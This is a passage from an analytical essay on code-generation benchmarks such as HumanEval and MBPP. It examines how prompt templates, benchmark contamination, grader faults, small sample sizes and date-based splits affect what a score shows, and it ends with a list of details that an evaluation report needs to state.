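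The fault affected Jin and Chen's method of using tests to overturn a reviewer's mistaken rejections. In Farrag's rerun with the tests uncalled, the method accepted 8 buggy MBPP programs that the reviewer had correctly rejected, compared with none when the tests were called. Farrag also found that the original code counted process startup time toward each program's time limit, so many correct programs failed their tests on a busy Windows machine.

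*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) shows how much scores for identical answers can vary with the scorer. The study compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with further-trained versions of it, using 421 problems from HumanEval and MBPP and 128 answers per problem. In this run, the further-trained versions mostly wrote broken Python, usually with an extra closing bracket. The cause is unknown. The table compares the base model with one of these versions, in percent.

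| Measure | Base model | Further-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| answers that are valid Python | 99.6 | 33.1 |
| pass@128, a larger Qwen model as judge | 97.2 | 96.4 |
| pass@128, judge's approval plus a syntax check | 97.2 | 66.5 |
| pass@128, running the tests | 44.2 | 28.3 |

The judge read the code without running it and approved 61% of this version's invalid programs. With 128 attempts per problem, one mistaken approval was enough for a pass.

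Running the tests exposed the damage, but the MBPP prompts didn't give the function names that the tests call, so many correct answers probably failed because they used different names. In a separate run that supplied the names, the base model's pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.5% to 79.4%. Fetanat cautions that the missing names affect both the test scores and the gap between them and the judge's scores.

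### Rewording a task and changing it

ReCode, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built in 2022, applies more than 30 changes that should preserve a prompt's meaning, such as rewording docstrings, renaming functions and altering the layout. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports results for two such layout changes on models from that period. Indenting with tabs instead of spaces cut the smallest InCoder model's HumanEval score from 18.9% to 14.6%. A 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model scored 51.8% either way, but switching to tabs changed its result on 14 of the 164 problems, with seven gained and seven lost.

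Newer experiments separate such noise from changes to the task itself. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), Akli, Cordy and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to alter HumanEval prompts in several ways, then gave the altered prompts to ten models. A second model checked the changes, and three researchers reviewed a sample. The table shows pass@1, in percent.

| Change to the prompt | Average of ten models | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
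|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| typos and formatting noise | 72.1 | 93.3 | 95.7 |
| vaguer wording, function name kept | 69.2 | 90.9 | 96.3 |
| vaguer wording, names changed too | 66.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| one requirement removed | 61.4 | 86.6 | 86.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4's score did not drop when prompts had typos or vaguer wording, but it fell 7.3 points when names changed as well. Akli and colleagues interpret losses from renaming as a sign that models use function names to retrieve memorized solutions. The test harness could also explain some of the loss. One altered prompt renames `intersperse` to `place_between`, but the researchers say they left the tests unchanged. The scores are too high for every renamed function to have failed, so either few functions were renamed or the harness handles most of the new names. If it doesn't handle some of them, part of the loss comes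 from tests calling functions by their old names.

The last row is a different kind of result because the rewording removes information from the task. In one example, "Insert a number between every two consecutive elements" becomes an instruction to insert the number into the list. A program that adds it at the end satisfies the new description but fails the old tests, although the worked example in this case still shows the intended behavior. Akli and colleagues made the same kind of change to LiveCodeBench, whose contest problems state their rules several times, in the text, a list of constraints and samples. The average loss there was only 0.9 points. The drop on HumanEval therefore reflects how little information its short prompts repeat, as well as how the models handle missing details.

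Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, used GPT-4 to make task descriptions incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers checked the altered descriptions and corrected the unsuitable ones. GPT-4's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 73.8% to 45.1% with incomplete descriptions, 34.8% with ambiguous ones and 6.7% with contradictory ones. On MBPP it fell from 38.6% to 10.4%, 15.6% and 8.4%, respectively.

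Larbi and colleagues treat this as a lack of robustness, which seems the wrong term when the description is contradictory. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a triangular prism, and its contradictory version also requests a textual formula. The model returned the volume and the formula and failed, but no program could satisfy both that request and the original tests. The sensible response is to ask which output was meant, but the harness cannot score a question as correct.

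However, the models were poor at noticing such defects. When asked to sort clear descriptions from unclear ones, they scored at best 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score measures the weakness better than the pass rates do.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Zhuo and colleagues offer a way to measure sensitivity problem by problem. They wrote 12 prompts in four styles (plain, role-playing, emotional, and with output requirements) and ran eight open models on HumanEval and three other benchmarks. Their score is the chance that two of the prompts, picked at random, give different results on the same problem. For a problem that a model solves under *m* of the 12 prompts, it is

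$$S = \frac{m(12-m)}{66}$$

where 66 is the number of possible pairs. A problem solved under six prompts gets 0.55, one solved under eleven gets 0.17, and one solved under all or none gets 0. On HumanEval, models with higher average scores were less sensitive. Part of that is arithmetic, because a model that solves nearly everything has few results left to change. Size alone didn't guarantee stability, since the Qwen1.5 models showed similar sensitivity from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

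The same arithmetic complicates comparisons over time. The six models from 2026 that Farrag tested as reviewers wrongly rejected 14.9% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 20.3% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. On the same programs and prompts, the rate for the older models in Jin and Chen's study rose from 41.9% to 60.7%. The longer prompt added 18.8 percentage points for the older models and only 5.4 for the newer ones, but its relative effect was nearly the same, multiplying the error rate by 1.45 for the older models and 1.37 for the newer ones.

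Newer models do not always gain less from extra help in the prompt. Rudyk and colleagues found that input-output examples raised the number of tasks solved by about 10% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3% for GPT-4o. Qwen showed the opposite trend, with examples lowering the number solved by about 5% for Qwen2 and raising it by 2% for Qwen2.5. These differences are a few tasks out of 195, so they are better evidence against a general rule than for any particular trend.

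The evidence that models have become more robust is strongest for prompt layout, where the gap between the best and worst formats shrank from 54 points for one 2023 version of GPT-4 to under 3 for GPT-4o. Newer models still lose points when a requirement is missing. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points when Akli and colleagues removed one, more than CodeLlama 7B, which lost 7.9 from a much lower starting score. A better model can ignore a misplaced tab, but it can only fill in a missing requirement by recalling the problem or guessing.

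## What a difference between two scores shows about coding ability

A program gets the same credit whether the model worked out a missing requirement, guessed it or remembered it. A benchmark score therefore depends on the model's skill, how much information the prompt contains, how much of the benchmark the model recalls, and how often the grader accepts a correct program. Stripping the template changes these last three at once, so a lower score on bare descriptions doesn't by itself show that the model had memorized the benchmark or that the stripped version is harder.

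### One drop, several explanations

A rough formula shows why. Let *r* be the share of problems whose solution the model recalls, *s* the share of the remaining problems that it solves using its skill and the information in the prompt, and *g* the share of its correct programs that the grader accepts. Then

$$\text{score} = g \times [\,r + (1 - r)\,s\,]$$

The table uses invented numbers. Each of the last three rows changes one quantity and leaves the others alone.

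| Invented case | *r* | *s* | *g* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full template | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 86% |
| recall disappears | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 80% |
| the prompt loses useful information | 0.30 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 80% |
| the grader rejects some correct programs | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 80% |

Each of the three changes lowers the score by 6 points, so an evaluator who saw only the two scores could not tell which change had occurred. The formula is also a simplification. A recalled program usually includes the function name that the tests call, so the grader would accept it more often than a program the model wrote from scratch.

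In the second row, the model can no longer recall 30% of the benchmark, but its score falls only 6 points because it can solve four in five of those problems anyway. If *s* were 0.95, the score would fall 1.5 points, or fewer than three HumanEval problems. The better a model codes, the less its score falls when recall stops working, so a small drop is poor evidence that a strong model is uncontaminated.

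Developers have stopped using a benchmark when they could trust neither *r* nor *g*. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leaked training data and tests that were too narrow or too wide.

### Adding controls one at a time

An evaluator can separate the causes with extra comparisons. The example below uses invented numbers to compare a model suspected of data leakage with a clean one. The evaluator runs the same tasks with and without the template, then switches to a grader that accepts any reasonable interface, and finally uses new tasks of equal difficulty. Scores are pass@1, in percent.

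| Tasks, prompt and grader | Clean model | Suspected model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| old tasks, full template, original tests | 70 | 88 | 18 |
| old tasks, bare description, original tests | 52 | 66 | 14 |
| old tasks, bare description, any interface accepted | 64 | 74 | 10 |
| new tasks, bare description, any interface accepted | 64 | 66 | 2 |

With the original tests, stripping lowers the clean model's score by 18 points and the suspected model's by 22. That 4-point difference probably understates the effect of recall. A lenient grader that accepts any interface restores 12 points to the clean model but only 8 to the suspected one, perhaps because the suspected model had memorized more of the interfaces. This reduces the drops to 6 and 14 points. The clean model's 6 points estimate the effect of losing information, and the other 8 points of the suspected model's drop are probably recall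 that depended on the template.

The last row shows the recall that remained after stripping. The clean model does as well on the new tasks as on the old ones, which suggests that the two sets are equally hard. The suspected model does 8 points worse on the new tasks, so it was probably still recalling old tasks from their descriptions. If the clean model had also lost 3 points, the new tasks would look harder, and the estimate for recall would shrink to 5. With the estimate at 8, 2 points of the original 18-point lead remain, and they are the best estimate of the difference in skill.

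A clean model is hard to find. Zheng and colleagues made a matched pair for RACE by deliberately contaminating one copy of a model, but an evaluator can't do this with a model already on sale. Two published models can serve as a rougher pair. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, for example, ERNIE reproduced nearly all of HumanEval and Hy3-preview very little of it. But the two differ in much besides contamination, and Hy3-preview is also contaminated, though less. The comparison model should at least score about the same as the suspected model on new tasks, since equal losses of information can lower a score by different numbers of points at 60% and at 90%.

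New tasks of equal difficulty are also hard to write. LBPP doesn't qualify, because its problems are harder by design.

### How much 164 problems can show

At a success rate of 80%, the standard error of a score on 164 problems is about 3.1 points. If two models were tested on separate sets of 164 problems, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 4.4 points. The gap would have to reach nearly 9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

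Models are normally tested on the same problems, which allows a more sensitive comparison called McNemar's test. The test ignores problems that both models solve or both fail. For the rest, it gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each problem.

Suppose one model solves 131 of HumanEval's 164 problems and another solves 139, a gap of 4.9 points. If their results differ on 12 problems and the second model solves 10 of those, the p-value is about 0.04. If their results differ on 40 and the second model solves 24 of those, it is about 0.27. A reader therefore needs each model's result on every problem to tell whether the gap is statistically significant.

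The same arithmetic explains why scores near 100% hide differences. If two models disagree on five problems and one of them wins all five, the p-value is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

In a single run, a model that solves all 164 HumanEval problems is not significantly better than one that solves 159 (97.0%). The few problems that strong models still fail may also be the faulty ones, in which case the last few points of the score reflect errors in the benchmark.

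Very low scores cause the opposite problem, because a score of zero can't fall any further when the prompt gets worse. *RealSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on requests worded the way real users write them, could not use tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. Only 19 of its 113 tasks were candidates, and the best model solved none of them, even from the original descriptions.

Comparing two drops takes more data than comparing two scores. In the invented example, suppose that moving from the full template to the bare description with the lenient grader makes the suspected model lose 30 problems and gain 7, while the clean model loses 20 and gains 10. For a model that loses *b* of *n* problems and gains *c*, the standard error of the drop is

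$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 3.5 points for the suspected model's drop and 3.3 for the clean model's. If the two drops are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 4.8 points. The 8-point effect attributed to recall is about 1.6 times that, which is not significant. An evaluator would need roughly 470 problems for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ together have 542.

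Running each problem many times reduces only the noise that comes from sampling the model's outputs. According to Epoch AI, evaluators of DeepSWE run its 113 tasks four times per model, and the published data include a run-to-run confidence interval. That interval describes how much the score would vary if the same tasks were run again. It doesn't cover the chance that a different 113 tasks would have suited the model better, which is what matters for a claim about general coding ability.

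### The memorization floor

Another approach is to remove information from a prompt and measure how much performance remains. Asjad (2026) applied it to a different coding task in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into readable code, but the original names are lost, so variables have labels such as `param_1`. A language model can then suggest meaningful names. If it suggests `count`, it may have inferred the name from what the variable does, or it may have recognized a textbook function.

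Asjad had Claude Sonnet 5 name the variables in 25 textbook functions and in 20 new, unpublished functions written after the analysis plan was fixed. The model then named them again from a version with scrambled labels, in which the same variable had different labels on different lines. Each function is compared with its own scrambled version, so differences in difficulty between functions can't affect the result. The score was the similarity between the suggested names and the original ones, measured against a chance level calculated from the model's vocabulary.

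| Functions | Similarity with intact labels | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| textbook | 0.367 | 0.257 |
| new | 0.309 | 0.237 |

The model did better than chance on both sets, and scrambling made almost no difference. On the new functions, the gain from refinement changed by 0.001, with a 95% interval from −0.034 to +0.030. A Gemini model gave the same result.

Performance also survived on the new functions, which no released model could have memorized, so the "memorization floor" cannot consist only of memory. Asjad acknowledges that the model may have inferred names from the operations, which scrambling left intact. Similarly, an evaluator who strips a HumanEval prompt and sees no drop in score cannot tell from that result alone whether the model remembered the problem or inferred what was removed.

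The design could work better on HumanEval if the evaluator deleted the description and kept the signature. A model that wrote a correct `is_happy` would almost certainly be recalling it, since the name doesn't reveal the rule about three consecutive letters, but a correct `has_close_elements(numbers, threshold)` could be a good guess from the signature. A clean model's score on the same prompts would show how many problems can be guessed this way.

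Two of Asjad's mistakes are relevant to anyone who strips prompts. The first version of the experiment renamed each variable consistently, so the code was as easy to follow as before. An early draft reported a result from that version, until a check showed that all the links between uses of the same variable had survived. Stripped prompts need a similar check for information that remains. HumanEval/136 without its signature still describes the input list and the output pair, so a stable score there doesn't show that the model can manage without interface information.

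The second mistake was in the grader. The prompt required descriptive function names, and the test software couldn't find the renamed functions. The software also mishandled the comments the prompt required. These faults made the refined code appear about 20 points worse than the decompiler's raw output. After the repairs, 75 of 125 refined programs passed, compared with 77 of the raw ones. Asjad found the faults by asking whether a 20-point deficit was believable, which is a good question to ask about any large drop after stripping.

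The study is small, and its comparison of old and new functions has limits. The two sets did not differ significantly on any of seven measures of difficulty, but with 20 and 25 functions only a large difference would have been significant. The new functions were somewhat shorter, averaging 9.1 lines against 12.4, and Asjad wrote them knowing the hypothesis. The original plan required a p-value below 0.05 from five pairs, which was impossible because the smallest value five pairs can produce is 0.0625.

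### Splitting problems by date

HumanEval and MBPP both date from 2021, so every current model could have trained on them. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) collected 511 programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded the date of each, so an evaluator can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ended.

The dates also let researchers compare old problems with new ones. On problems from the contest site LeetCode, a DeepSeek model did much worse on those released after August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse on those from November 2023 onward, which was its stated cutoff. The template can't explain these drops, because the old and new LeetCode problems have the same format and kind of starter code. Jain and colleagues used the contest sites' difficulty ratings to remove the hardest problems and sort the rest into three bands. This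 makes it less likely that a change in difficulty caused the drops, though the ratings are only approximate.

The LiveCodeBench paper found that many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench, and suggests that these models may have overfit to HumanEval. But LiveCodeBench's contest problems are harder and may need different skills, so this comparison has the same weakness as the comparison with LBPP.

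A drop in score after the cutoff can have causes other than leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that, without a model of how knowledge fades for recent material, such a gap could be legitimate, because a model may know less about recent subjects. In *LiveK12Bench* (2026), a set of school exam questions, five models each scored 3.0 to 7.0 points higher on 358 questions from around June 2025 than on questions from March 2026 sampled in the same way. The paper takes this as evidence that newer questions reduce contamination, but the older exams might have been easier. A model with a cutoff before June 2025 would have been a useful control.

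The absence of a drop is also inconclusive. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the statements of 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on original problems published after their training cutoffs, but they showed no clear decline on the rewritten ones. Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't mean the models were uncontaminated. They also took 40 scientific papers known to be in an open model's training data and estimated which training documents most influenced its answers to questions about them. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions copied from the abstracts, but for only 17.5% of questions that a model had written from the same papers.

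This seems to conflict with the MBPP+ experiment in which rewording hardly changed scores. One explanation is that simple exercises appear online in many versions, so a model can recognize them in any wording, while a contest problem may have only a few copies. The two experiments also used different models, so this is only a guess.

*InteractBench* (2026), another benchmark of contest problems, found no sudden drop in scores at the cutoff for six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. However, its check could hardly have found one, because it plots the average score on all problems released in or after a given year. As that year moves toward the cutoff, contaminated problems gradually leave the average, so a sharp fall at the cutoff would appear as a slope. Plotting each year separately would show the sharp fall.

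A problem published after a model's training cutoff can still be familiar to the model. When Yang and colleagues asked models to predict the output of LeetCode solutions, earlier models did worse on problems from after their cutoff, but the newest reasoning models showed essentially no gap. The researchers suspect that people keep using the same common coding patterns. If so, testing on later problems prevents models from recalling the exact problem but doesn't necessarily test much beyond familiar material.

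### Changing familiar tasks

MaxxBench, published by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo in October 2026, modifies 89 DeepSWE tasks that agents may already know. It makes small changes to the requirements or the starting code, such as requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the solutions and tests to match, so an agent that repeats the old answer fails. DeepSWE's tests check what the code does, not how it is written, which should reduce interface mismatch.

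The researchers behind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran the comparison with two models:

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Each original task was run four times and each changed task twice. If every run were independent, the standard error of each drop would be about 4 points, so both drops are probably real. The 2.5-point difference between them is smaller than that standard error, so it doesn't show that Kimi had overfitted more.

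The drops also don't measure how much of the loss comes from familiarity. The changed tasks may be harder, and neither model is known to be free of contamination. A requirement for lowercase filenames adds little difficulty, so overfitting is a plausible explanation, but measuring its effect would require a model that had never seen DeepSWE.

The same paper's second experiment has something closer to a control. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an automatic judge looked for cases where a model stated a rule that appeared only in the hidden tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro did this on 9 of 63 tasks and its predecessor, Kimi-K3, on 1. The difference is significant under the paired test whether or not Kimi-K3's one task is among the nine. Both models faced the same tasks, so task difficulty can't explain it. A more capable model might guess more hidden rules, but some were very specific,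 such as the four vocal ranges for a piece of choral music.

HumanEval and MBPP could have versions of this kind too. The MBPP+ study that changed one piece of logic per task already works this way.

### Which prompt suits which use

A score is most informative when the test resembles the way people will use the model. No single prompt form suits every use.

| Use | Suitable prompt | Suitable grader |
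|---|---|---|
| completing a function in an editor | signature and docstring | the original tests |
| answering a plain request | a clear description | tests that accept any reasonable interface |
| writing code for an existing project | description and exact interface | tests that enforce the interface |
| making existing tests pass | description and visible tests | further hidden tests |
| following a house style | description and style rules, with no supplied code that breaks them | the tests plus a style check |

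The standard HumanEval prompt fits code completion in an editor well, where a programmer has typed a signature and docstring and wants the editor to fill in the body. Removing the signature would make the test less realistic for that use. MBPP's prompt fits a developer who writes the tests first.

MBUPP's lenient grading suits plain requests, but not code that has to fit into an existing project.

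House style includes much more than names and line lengths. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR compared automated grading with the judgment of maintainers, who decide which changes to accept into a project, and found that many changes that passed the tests would have been rejected. METR warns that a naive reading of scores can overestimate how useful agents are without further prompting or human feedback, but doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

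Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades solutions by such standards. Maintainers of open-source projects write the criteria, the score is a weighted total, and a solution that fails a blocking criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The same method could be used for small functions, but a 10-line exercise involves few design decisions that a model could get wrong.

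### The case for keeping the template

The template has advantages. A signature and a few examples specify a task precisely, so a failure is more likely to come from the model. The template also lets the original tests run without a special grader, whose own mistakes could change the score. It suits base models too, which can continue a half-written function but often can't handle a plain request.

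Keeping it also makes new results comparable with those from the past five years, at least where the dataset version and surrounding instructions match. Stripped versions are hard to compare even with each other.

Stripping the template from a prompt does less to counter contamination than it seems, because a model can still recall much of what it memorized. A team comparing two versions of its own model is often better off using the full prompt, provided that neither version trained on extra benchmark material. Both versions then get the same information from the prompt, though it may still help one more than the other.

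The strongest objections are that MBPP's prompts show the tests used for grading and that a supplied function name interferes with tests of naming style. An evaluator can fix both by grading on hidden tests and by giving a description without a signature only when the template would settle the requirement being tested.

### What a report needs to state

Developers often publish too little for readers to judge a score. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that results for coding agents come with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools and sampling, which makes it easy to compare scores that aren't comparable. A HumanEval or MBPP result needs the following details:

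- The dataset version and the number of problems.
- The complete prompt for at least one problem, including solved examples, visible tests and any chat markers.
- For a stripped benchmark, the converted descriptions themselves and an account of what was removed.
- The temperature, the number of programs per problem, the limit on reply length and the number of runs.
- The rules for extracting code, and whether unusable replies count as failures.
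- The function names, argument orders and return types that the grader accepts.
- The time limit and the hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing set-up alone can shift agents' scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models. Short functions need far fewer resources but still face time limits.
- The model's training cutoff, any search for benchmark problems in its training data, and the rule that decided what counted as a match.
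- The result for every problem under every condition, so that readers can run a paired test or leave out problems they distrust.
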